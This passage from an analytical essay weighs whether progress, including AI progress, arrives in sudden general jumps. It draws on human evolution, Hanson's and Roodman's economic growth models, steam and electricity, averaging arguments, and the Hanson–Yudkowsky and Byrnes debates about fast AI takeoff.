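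Yudkowsky admits that we can't infer much from this about how large the returns were. Most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably comes from how their brains work rather than from brain size. Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours, so there was probably no strong recent pressure for brains to grow.

The human brain grew quickly by evolutionary standards. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reports that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the past 550 million. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 68 million years. But the human brain has never been the largest, since elephants and whales have larger ones.

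### Selection, culture and a missing ability

Yudkowsky's inference is strongest if natural selection had already been favouring the abilities that now set humans apart. AI Impacts doubts that it had. Selection favours traits that help animals survive and reproduce, and a talent for rocketry would not have helped an ape on the savanna do either. If chimpanzees were not selected for human skills, a modest change in what selection favoured could produce a huge difference in those skills without any leap in the traits it had been improving. On this view, selection for human-like success could have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was only somewhat worse than people at human skills.

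Population figures give this some support. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses estimates that imply about 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, fewer than live in many cities today. Judged by number of descendants, humans had done well by then, but not extraordinarily well.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson attributes most of the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture. He thinks a human who grew up without it would not be much better than a chimpanzee. Humans became able to accumulate discoveries because they could watch a neighbour do something, match the movements to their own bodies and control those movements finely enough to repeat them. Language made this easier. Hanson says that the two species' brains have much the same architecture. Each of these abilities needed only a modest improvement on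 what chimpanzees can do, but together the improvements carried humans past a threshold.

A simple calculation illustrates how such a threshold could work. Suppose that each generation of a band discovers one new technique and passes on a share r of everything it knows. The number of techniques then settles at

1 / (1 − r)

If r is 50 per cent, the band ends up with two techniques. If r is 90 per cent, it ends up with ten, and if r is 99 per cent, with a hundred. Going from 90 to 99 per cent makes people only a tenth better at passing things on, but the band ends up with ten times as many techniques, though it takes hundreds of generations to get there. Once people lose nothing, only faster discovery helps.

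Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of reply and took it seriously. If the human advantage came from crossing a threshold once, nobody should expect a better brain to produce another such leap. He answers that humans may have barely crossed it, since people still can't copy a complete skill from one head to another. He also asks why printing seemed to bring larger returns than speech or writing if the important threshold lay so far in the past. But printing caused no clear jump in the number of books, which weakens this example.

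His better point is that culture and individual ability depend on each other. Chimpanzees that could share their knowledge perfectly would probably still never understand linear algebra. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of the Moon landing was due to brains rather than culture if either would have achieved almost nothing without the other.

Another possibility is that evolution supplied one missing ability to an animal that was already very capable. A chimpanzee has excellent perception, good control of its body and a sound grasp of space and of other chimpanzees, but it lacks the ability to handle symbols, as in grammar or arithmetic. If this gap was holding back nearly everything else, then by Amdahl's law a narrow change in the brain could have had very general results. Engineers would seldom leave such a gap open for long, because they work on many abilities at once and copy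 whatever works, whereas one species can't normally acquire another's genes.

Hanson's reply is the strongest of these because it best explains the timing. Roodman cites an estimate that language developed 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. People lived by foraging for most of the time since then, and we gained nearly all the power that now separates us from chimpanzees in the last 10,000 years, while our brains changed little. Culture can explain that delay, but a leap in individual intelligence can't explain it alone. The missing ability fits Hanson's account well, as one of the things culture needed. The point about selection shows that evolution is a poor guide to how fast a deliberate effort would progress, but it doesn't explain what happened.

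Yudkowsky's example therefore shows that a fairly modest change to a mind can eventually have enormous and very general effects, but it is much weaker evidence that such effects arrive quickly.

### Hanson's growth modes

Total world output is about as broad a measure as anyone has. Hanson modelled two million years of it as a sequence of growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. The table below shows the version he preferred. The times for a tenfold gain and the last column follow from his figures.

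| Mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold gain | Growth in output from the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 744,000 years | About 480 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 3,000 years | About 190 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 21 years | Over 590 times |

Output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and it grows about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. These are by far the largest general changes in this history. But they are changes in the growth rate, and output itself didn't suddenly rise by the same factors.

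The difference is easier to see in Hanson's simpler version, which adds the output of the different sectors. It needs four modes to fit the data, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Farming output matches foraging output in about 4700 BC. In the two thousand years around that date, total output grows by a factor of 2.2, whereas foraging alone would have raised it by 0.6 per cent. By AI Impacts' formula, this put the world about 265,000 years ahead of its old trend.

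That is far more than the atomic bomb's 7,000 years, but only because earlier growth was so slow. Output grew by an average of 1.2 per cent every thirty years, so nobody alive at the time could have noticed the change. Farming was also many advances rather than one, since people developed its many crops, animals and tools in several parts of the world.

The date of 2020 for industry looks odd, since the world had factories long before. It comes from the formula that Hanson uses in his preferred version to combine an old sector x with a new sector y:

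total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate of the total is an average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. For farming, a is 2.4, so once farming was twice as large as foraging, it had 84 per cent of the weight. For industry, a is only 0.094, so a new sector twice as large as the old one has less than 52 per cent of the weight. Hanson suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and workers, while industry and farming helped each other. For example, better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology then improved farms.

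Hanson calls the change to farming sharp and the change to industry smooth, relative to how fast the economy was growing at the time. In calendar time, the change to farming was slower. On his figures, the new sector's weight took about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent for farming, and about 430 years for industry.

In both cases the fast-growing part of the economy existed long before it was large enough to affect total growth, much as aeroplanes improved for years before they could compete with ocean liners. The number of scientific journals has doubled every 15 years or so since about 1750, when the world economy was doubling about once a century. Hanson takes this as a weak hint that what was new about the industrial age was how specialists developed and shared knowledge.

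The model's forecasting record is mixed. Hanson fitted both versions to data up to 1900 and compared their predictions with the twentieth century, in which output grew 37-fold. The simple version predicted 35-fold growth and the preferred version 22-fold. The preferred version also implies that the world economy should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020, but according to Roodman the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson used the two past transitions to suggest that a still faster mode might follow, but two is very few to generalise from.

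### Steps or a smooth curve?

The rival view is that growth has been speeding up all along. Its simplest form is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is steady, and if B is more than zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The usual explanation is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. An idea can spread to everyone without being used up, so a larger population gets more benefit from each one.

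Roodman fitted a version of this model, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He estimated B at 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. On this view, farming and industry were bends in one long growth curve rather than separate jumps. Like the hyperbola fitted to the Royal Navy's ships, the formula reaches infinity at a definite date, for which Roodman's median estimate is 2047. He doesn't expect infinite output, and reads the result as a sign that growth may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

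The two models disagree sharply about the farming era. In Hanson's model, output grew about 190-fold during that era while farming's underlying growth rate stayed constant. Roodman's formula implies that growth should have become about 18 times faster over the same range of output. Good records would make it easy to tell which model fits better.

The records are very poor. Nearly all figures for early world output are estimates of population multiplied by a guess at income per person. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier. For the thousand years after AD 1, the economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that average income fell from $467 to $453, while a method devised by the economist Brad De Long gives a rise from $404 to $494. One historical database lists the uncertainty as 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

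The figures for foragers are even less reliable. Hanson took his estimate of half a million people in about 750,000 BC from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for inhabited area and population density and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss quickly assumed that the paper contained an error. If the larger number were right, there would have been more than twice as many people in 750,000 BC as in 10,000 BC, and Hanson's first mode would disappear.

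Roodman instead uses estimates that Edward Deevey published in 1960. These imply a doubling about every 206,000 years between 1 million BC and 25,000 BC, which is close to Hanson's 224,000. The agreement isn't very reassuring, because Hanson had rejected Deevey's numbers as forty-year-old speculation.

Some conclusions hold despite these problems. When Roodman moved all his figures up or down in line with the database's uncertainty, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. Growth has clearly sped up over ten thousand years, but the data are much less clear about whether it did so in steps.

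Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020) tests and rejects the claim that until the twentieth century the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output, which would make B equal to one. In the discussion of the essay, Roodman replied that any B above zero still gives accelerating growth, but he accepted that the acceleration might have come in episodes. He was impressed by the essay's radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Garfinkel thought that if growth wasn't smoothly accelerating, each era had most likely been a mess with a rough upper limit on how fast it could grow.

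Another participant in that discussion could see why farming might cause a sharp change. Total food is what people forage plus what they farm, and growth speeds up once the farmed part becomes large. But he thought there were too many explanations of sudden change over the last ten thousand years for any of them to be compelling.

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented test, and it fits the smooth curve only moderately well. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as 1820's. When he fitted it to all the data, output from 1820 to 1913 rose increasingly above the model's predictions, and since 1960 it has fallen increasingly below them. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends* (2020) mentions a very crude graph on which the Industrial Revolution lies almost exactly on trend,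 but AI Impacts has no considered view on the question.

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, offers different evidence for episodes. He finds that productivity tends to rise by equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and that those amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On balance, a few periods of unusually fast acceleration seem more likely than a perfectly smooth curve, though even those periods lasted at least decades.

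### More people or richer people

World output also combines growth in population with growth in income per person, so it doubles if the population doubles and everyone stays as poor as before. For most of history, population growth accounted for most of the increase. On the figures above, people in AD 1 were hardly richer than the foragers of 10,000 BC, though this comparison is partly circular because Roodman had to assume the foragers' income. Still, farming seems to have fed far more people without making the average person much better off.

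Industry made people richer. Roodman reports that output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 137 years and about 29-fold in two centuries. These figures are probably too low, because standard measures miss many improvements in the quality and variety of goods. De Long allows for those improvements with an extra fourfold gain between 1800 and 2000, but Roodman calls the adjustment rough and leaves it out. Either way, the general improvement was enormous, and it built up through small gains each year.

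### Steam and electricity

General-purpose technologies, which most of the economy can use, are the most likely source of a general jump within the industrial era. Steam drove pumps, mills, railways and ships, and electricity later powered an even wider range of machines.

In 2004 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam had added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. His method, growth accounting, multiplies each kind of equipment's share of national income by how fast that equipment grew or improved. A technology with a tiny share therefore can't add much, however good it is. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but by Crafts's estimate steam added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth before 1830. It added about 0.2 points a year from 1830 to 1850, about 0.4 from 1850 to 1870 and about 0.3 from 1870 to 1910.

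Together, those contributions raised output per worker by about 27 per cent over the eighty years after 1830. Steam had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's patent, once high-pressure engines had made it much cheaper to use. Growth accounting may understate the total, since it can miss indirect effects such as new towns and markets along the railways. But those effects would have to be gigantic to turn a 27 per cent gain into a tenfold one, and many of them would have come even later.

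Electric motors were slow to change factories because, as the economic historian Paul David explained in 1990, owners had arranged their buildings around the shafts that carried steam power. A steam-powered factory typically had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else.

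The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, run only the ones they needed and move into lighter, single-storey buildings. This required new factories, and it made little sense to abandon old ones that still worked. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

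A technology that most kinds of work can eventually use may still take effect gradually, because it spreads slowly or because its users must rebuild a lot first. Electricity reached nearly everything, but each factory had to reorganise separately. A technology that eventually made every job ten times as productive would raise productivity by less than 3 per cent a year if its effects spread evenly over eighty years.

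## Why general gains are rarer: what the cases share and where they differ

Steam and electricity eventually helped most of the economy, but slowly. The other cases differ from them in most ways, but in nearly all of them the best gain on a single task was much larger than the gain on a broader measure.

| Case | Narrow gain | Broad measure | Did the broad measure jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 10¹² times fewer steps for the maximum subarray problem | Speed of mixed-integer solvers | Slightly. The best-known step was almost tenfold, at most three and a half years of progress |
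| Computer chips | Google's TPU ran neural networks 29 times as fast as a server processor | Speed of ordinary processors | No. It rose about 400-fold over 24 years |
| Explosives | Over 2,000 times the energy per kilogram | Explosive energy per dollar | No, though the full cost of destroying a city may have fallen fast by 1950 |
| Software development | 17 times as many lines of code | Software releases | No. They rose 1.3 times |
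| Training methods | Distillation kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities for 3 per cent of the compute | Compute needed for a given loss | Possibly. The transformer was worth 4 to 17 years of progress |
| AI models of 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score up from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent | Epoch Capabilities Index | No. The best model was a month or two ahead of trend |
| The human mind | Better copying of other people's skills | Human population | No. There were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC |
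| Farming and industry | Farming output grew about 250 times as fast as foraging output | World output | Its growth rate rose sharply, but over centuries |

The transformer comes closest to a general jump. "Broad" is relative here, since solver speed covers many more problems than one algorithm does but far less than world output. The cases also aren't a random sample, because people study the atomic bomb and the TPU for their spectacular narrow gains. At least five explanations for the pattern have some support, and several can be true at once.

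### Special structure

A method can be very fast when it exploits something peculiar to its task, but the speedup doesn't extend to tasks that lack that feature. Shor's algorithm needs a repeating pattern, and the TPU needs arithmetic that works with 8-bit numbers.

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to make this observation a mathematical law. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that, under these theorems, no algorithm does better than any other on average across all possible problems of a given type, weighted equally. People often cite the theorems to argue that a general-purpose algorithm is impossible.

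Suppose a program is told whether each of two mushrooms is poisonous and has to predict whether a third is. There are eight ways to label three mushrooms as poisonous or safe. If all eight are equally likely, the third mushroom is poisonous half the time, whatever the first two were. A program that predicts the third will be the same as the second is therefore right half the time, and so is a program that always predicts the opposite.

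In reality, mushrooms that look alike tend to be alike in other ways. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the theorems absurd for any real situation. It adds that the assumption would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts our experience.

One can quantify the objection with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million ones has a very short program, but most strings don't, because there are few short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ by more than a hundred. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that real data sets are highly compressible, so they look nothing like the data the theorems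 assume. It also finds that neural networks prefer simple patterns, and that GPT models do so even before training.

If simpler problems are more likely than complicated ones, some algorithms beat others on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves this for a bias towards simplicity that favours no particular class of structured problem. But the algorithms it describes are impractical, because a computer can only approach their answers in the limit.

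The theorems therefore don't explain why general gains are rare. The weaker claim that a general gain needs some structure shared by most tasks still holds. Algorithms for single problems are consistent with it, since they use structure that most other tasks lack. Processors and the transformer both show that shared structure exists, because every program runs on transistors and the transformer found patterns in text, speech and images.

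### Limited shares of the whole

Amdahl's law explains the software figures best. AI sped up the writing of code, but people still had to review it and decide what to build. The law limited processors much less in their best decades, because nearly all of a program's running time depended on transistor speed.

*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, an essay also titled "The Curve of Capability", extends this reasoning to all progress. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway rise in an AI's abilities.) The essay claims that each doubling of resources produces roughly the same increase in capability. Adding half a megabyte of memory to an old Amiga computer felt about as useful as adding 2,048 megabytes to a recent PC, because each doubled the memory. In chess and Go, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. In the essay's account, even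 the atomic bomb fits this pattern, because it took the labour of 130,000 people and its first uses killed about as many people as the worst conventional raids.

In the discussion below the essay, the author attributed the rule partly to a general version of Amdahl's law. An applied mathematician objected that breakthroughs in that field often speed up most of a problem, not 5 per cent of it. The author replied that there is always a bigger problem in which the solved one was only 5 per cent of the work. The mathematician thought this unfairly changed the standard, since anyone can invent a bigger problem afterwards, and the original one stays solved.

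The objection is right about problems chosen after the breakthrough, because a rule can never fail if its defenders can always point to a bigger problem. It has less force when people chose the bigger problem in advance. Firms wanted finished software before they bought any AI tools, so it is fair to ask what share of the work of producing it the tools affect. That share is a matter of fact, and it could be 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

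### Earlier effort on what people value

AI Impacts gives an economic reason why valuable measures should improve smoothly. Suppose today's bullets travel at 100 metres a second, and guns would become a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500. Gun makers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to produce the faster gun. If it does cost that much, bullet speed jumps, but buyers get hardly any more value for their money. The first atomic bombs roughly fit this description.

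By the same logic, measures that nobody cares about can jump easily. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might soar if one rich person took an interest. Broad measures such as the cost of transport are much less likely to jump, because so many people have already spent so long looking for improvements.

The argument assumes that people can foresee the gain. The gun makers know about the threshold, but few people foresaw nuclear weapons. The argument also works better for the cost of making each item than for the cost of inventing it, which the developer pays only once. Development made up most of the cost of the first atomic bombs. Software is an extreme case, because another copy costs almost nothing. Heavy effort may therefore keep a new technology from being a bargain at first without preventing a steep fall in cost soon afterwards. AI Impacts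 describes the argument as theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

The transformer doesn't fit this explanation well. Many researchers were already trying to improve language models, yet this new design still cut the compute they needed by a large factor.

### Complementary changes

Hanson told AI Impacts that big ideas usually need many small matching ones before they work, which spreads out the gains. He gave the example of the best locomotives since about 1800, where the biggest steps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. Electric motors needed new factory buildings, and AI coding tools need faster ways of reviewing code. Faster processors needed few matching changes because old programs ran faster on them, which may be why they brought such a large general gain.

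But a need for matching parts can also cause a jump. If ten improvements each multiply a machine's output by 1.26, adding them one at a time produces a tenfold gain in ten modest steps. If the machine does nothing until all ten are in place, its output goes from zero to its full level when the last one is added. The atomic bomb was more like the second case, because most of the inventions behind it produced no explosion by themselves.

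When an improvement requires several changes that depend on each other, progress is therefore gradual only if some of the changes are useful before the rest are made. This is usually true in an economy, since one factory can install electric motors before others do. Whether it is true for a new kind of AI is one of the main points in dispute.

### Counting measures

There are also far more narrow measures than broad ones. AI Impacts expects miles per dollar on a Xootr scooter to be jumpier than miles per dollar on scooters in general, and expects that to be jumpier than miles per dollar for all transport. Transport includes thousands of measures as specific as the Xootr one.

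Suppose there are 1,000 narrow measures and ten broad ones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of jumping in a given decade. We should then expect ten narrow jumps per decade and one broad jump per century. Narrow jumps would be a hundred times as common even though breadth has no effect on a measure's chance of jumping. Someone who collected famous jumps might wrongly conclude from this ratio that breadth prevents them.

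A list of famous jumps is therefore poor evidence. Better evidence would be the share of measures of each kind that jumped. AI Impacts' comparison of product features with product performance comes closest to providing this, but it included only six trends in product performance. Counting also can't fully explain the difference between narrow and general gains, because lines of code rose far more than releases among the same developers over the same period.

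### What averaging does to a leap

Suppose a broad measure gives equal weight to 20 fields, and one of them improves a hundredfold while the others stay the same. The geometric mean multiplies the 20 gains together and takes the twentieth root:

(100 × 1¹⁹)^(1/20) = 1.26

The hundredfold leap has become a gain of 26 per cent. Other averages give different answers, and each corresponds to an assumption about what people do with the improvement:

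| What stays the same | Average | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of work, as in Amdahl's law | Harmonic | 1.05 times |
| The share of spending on each field | Geometric | 1.26 times |
| The time spent on each field, as in Gustafson's enlarged jobs | Arithmetic | 5.95 times |

Measured by the geometric mean, a tenfold general gain would require a tenfold improvement in all 20 fields, or a hundredfold improvement in ten of them while the others stayed the same. If only one field improved, it would have to improve by a factor of 10²⁰.

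Suppose each field has a 1 per cent chance of a hundredfold leap in any year, independently of the others. At least ten would leap in the same year about once in 600 trillion years. Even if each had a 10 per cent chance, this would happen only about once in 140,000 years. A general jump would therefore almost certainly need a common cause, a single change that improves many fields at once.

The chance of a common cause is very hard to estimate from the record of narrow jumps. Suppose a discovery that improves all 20 fields a hundredfold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in any year. This raises the yearly chance of a leap in a particular field only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, which nobody would notice, but it makes general jumps hundreds of billions of times more likely. The absence of past general jumps doesn't help much either, because with odds of 1 in 1,000 a year, two centuries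 would pass without one 82 per cent of the time.

Some broad gains have a common cause. Smaller transistors sped up nearly every program, and electricity changed nearly every industry, but both took decades. A general jump needs a common cause that acts quickly, and people disagree about whether AI will provide one.

### Hanson's many small tools

Hanson thinks this very unlikely. He told AI Impacts that most of the value of tools, in both industry and education, comes from specific ones. If a tool provides a thousandth of the value in some activity, making it 50 per cent better adds only 0.05 per cent to the total. If intelligence is also a large collection of partly general tools, most improvements to it should be small too.

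Hanson's clearest measurement uses citations, or how often later papers refer to a piece of research. The most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the distribution has the same shape in every field, even mathematics, with its famous theorems. Hanson has admitted that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on its size, in which case every field would look the same however big its breakthroughs were. He thinks this is unlikely.

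Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about the brain in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). He believes the brain has many different modules and uses several for each task, so improving one module raises overall performance only a little. He compares this to the economy, where better software gave Google a big advantage in its own industry but not in every other industry.

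*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces fifteen reasons Hanson has given for doubting that one small team's AI could suddenly overtake the world. One is that many modules contribute to every task, which would explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Another is that a system's overall design had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research. A reader complained that the studies Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

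Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found it more plausible that a few insights might produce an AI system that learns very quickly how to improve at many things. The finished system could be as complicated as Hanson expects, but its complexity would have come from a small set of learning algorithms. This is a good answer to his argument about modules, because building a mind with thousands of parts need not require a separate invention for each part.

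Hanson also said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That looks much less likely now, but his claim about small steps doesn't depend on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index has so far risen steadily, which is consistent with the claim about small steps.

### One algorithm, and AlphaZero

If intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, people might discover it in a single step, and a discovery that valuable should cause a jump. AI Impacts lists some reasons to take this idea seriously, including that evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly and that the kinds of thinking needed to play Go may be enough for a large class of other mental work.

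AI Impacts found the argument weak. Many inventions are simple, yet large jumps are rare, so simplicity alone doesn't make a jump likely. The algorithm may also be known already. If deep learning is the right method and mainly needs more hardware, we would usually expect gradual progress. AI Impacts applied the same test to other arguments about AI and found no convincing reason to expect an exception, though it called the question open. For instance, the ability to copy a new AI system cheaply can amplify a jump but doesn't seem to create one. People can also copy a new audio player cheaply, and it usually replaces a slightly worse player on each machine.

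The best-known example in favour of a simple general method is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind. It learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. A later program, AlphaZero, used much the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence against Hanson's view, because it improved very quickly without using anything people had learned about Go.

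Hanson accepted that this was a big advance but thought it fitted the usual distribution of advances in computing. He argued that one large earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. AI Impacts questioned whether people had previously put much effort into building one system to play several games, but hadn't investigated the question.

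AlphaZero's generality was also limited to board games with fixed rules, where both players see everything and a computer can play millions of practice games. In the terms used for other technologies, it was a fairly general improvement within board games but a narrow one within mental work. But it shows that one method can replace a lot of specialised knowledge, which we would expect less if Hanson's picture of many small tools were right.

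### Byrnes's new learning algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case for a general jump. Byrnes believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In his view, it is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet people with this kind of brain invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot without anyone redesigning their brain, and Byrnes expects a future AI to pick up new work in the same way.

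If he is right, such an algorithm would be the kind of common cause that a general jump needs. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything clearly impressive, researchers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field. That might take two years at most, or happen within one training run. He thinks training could need as little hardware as a single gaming graphics chip.

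Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden breakthrough that could have come years earlier. His exceptions are a new shape of baseball bat, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but they are mostly narrow improvements. He also compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved question in mathematics with a million-dollar prize, whose proof may turn out to be short but still hard to find.

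A critic replied that a weak and inefficient version of the new AI would come first. Companies would run it on huge numbers of chips, combine it with language models and improve it over several years. Another reader added that evolution works by small changes, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. A third answered that engineers needn't repeat that history. A modern steam engine descends from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies its parts in the wrong order may not have a working engine until the last part is in place.

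Byrnes's own comparison is with AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled player and then very little more to take far beyond it. Progress in Go was more gradual than this suggests. Go programs as a whole took years to pass through the human range, and many were useful opponents along the way, although AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best within about 25 hours of one training run.

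He finds some support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he asks whether researchers soon get a method close to its best possible efficiency, or spend thousands of person-years finding improvements that together add up to orders of magnitude. He argues that changes to the learning algorithm since the transformer have added little, which favours the first view and so a sudden arrival for his new kind of AI. He doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence.

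The human brain is good evidence that one learning system can handle an enormous range of tasks, so Byrnes's case for a common cause is worth taking seriously. His case for speed is much weaker, because the figure of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess and a simple core can still take a long time to develop. As his critic pointed out, a guide of about 30 pages could explain much of how a modern language model works, yet developing such models took years of research.

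### What would change their minds

The two sides have been fairly specific about some of the evidence that would matter:

- Hanson told AI Impacts that he would be influenced by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or by important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He has also said that unusually concentrated citations in machine learning would count against him.
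- AI Impacts would expect more jumps if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial one on a measure that people had already been working on. It would accept the argument from one algorithm given good reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.
- The author of "The Curve of Capability" said that a fast general method for NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems whose answers are quick to check, would refute the essay's rule.

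Byrnes's view is harder to test. In *Foom & Doom 1* he doubts that language models will ever start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would have been wrong about what they lack, but that wouldn't settle how suddenly AI improves, since they might have got there gradually. He also expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence, so its absence today is little evidence against him. A brain-like system that did useful work for several years while remaining well below human level would be stronger evidence against him, because his view makes that unlikely.

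AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is also badly suited to AI, because ten years of progress at the recent growth rate of time horizons would be about a billionfold gain. A more useful criterion would be whether a single new model beats the previous best by at least a year's progress on tests that cover many kinds of work and still leave room for improvement.

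## What a general tenfold jump would imply

A general tenfold jump could equal anything from about a year of ordinary progress to more than a century of it, depending on what becomes ten times better. A model that was a year ahead of its rivals on every kind of test would be a general jump by any reasonable standard for AI, but it wouldn't make the economy ten times as productive, or even make research ten times as fast.

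### Ten times what?

Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. If training was already becoming ten times more efficient each year, which is Ho's best guess, the discovery equals one year of progress. At a more cautious estimate of three times a year, it equals about two years. Both jumps are too small for AI Impacts to report.

The company might prefer to use as much compute as before and get a better model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of 2.72. If a tenfold gain in efficiency works like ten times the compute, it adds

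6.5 × ln 10 = 15 points

which is again about a year of progress at the frontier. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the new model could handle tasks about eight times as long.

A tenfold rise in output per person across the whole economy would be a far bigger change. At 2 per cent growth a year, it would take about 116 years. A better model could hardly cause this by itself, because so much work happens away from a computer. Even if AI made half of all work instant, people would get through the same mix of work only twice as fast.

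The same arithmetic applies to research. If a laboratory's staff become ten times faster, but half of a project's time goes to experiments that run no faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. A project that used to take a year would take between six and seven months.

| What becomes ten times better | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency | One year of progress at 10 times a year, or two years at 3 times |
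| Length of task that an AI system can complete | 13 months of progress, if the length doubles every four months |
| Speed of research staff, with half of the time spent on experiments | Research 1.8 times as fast |
| Output per person in the whole economy | 116 years of growth at 2 per cent |

### When finding is as easy as checking

A much more extreme general gain would be a practical way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or so by looking for repeated numbers, but filling in the grid takes far longer. Computer scientists call the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time P, and those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time NP. If P = NP, a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one.

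One fast program for satisfiability would be enough for all these problems. Satisfiability is the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable to meet a set of conditions, such as "a or b", "c or not a" and "not b or not c". Making a and c true and b false meets all three. With 300 variables, there are more possible choices than atoms in the observable universe. Any program that checks solutions, whether to sudokus or factory timetables, works through simple logical steps, and one can write each step as conditions of this kind. The satisfiability program could then find a solution that the checker would accept.

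This would even bypass the limit on finding a lock's combination by trial, because someone with the lock's design could translate it into conditions on the combination and solve them.

The method would have to be practical, though. If the number of steps grew as n¹⁰⁰, a problem of size 10 would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) sets that difficulty aside and describes a world called Algorithmica, where P = NP and everyone knows the method. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) treats a fast method that relies on random choices as equivalent in spirit to P = NP.

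In Algorithmica, chip designers would get the best possible layout by defining what makes a layout good. Programmers would describe the output they wanted, and the computer would work out how to produce it. A computer could prove any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write out the proof. To learn a skill, it would look for the simplest program that gave the same answers as a human expert, so it could learn English grammar from enough examples of correct and incorrect sentences. As Impagliazzo points out, this assumes that people use some simple method for understanding grammar.

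The same power would ruin most computer security. Attackers could break any code as easily as its designers had made it, and a computer could learn to imitate another machine or a person. Proof of identity would have to depend on physical measurements, and any file accessible over an insecure line would effectively be public.

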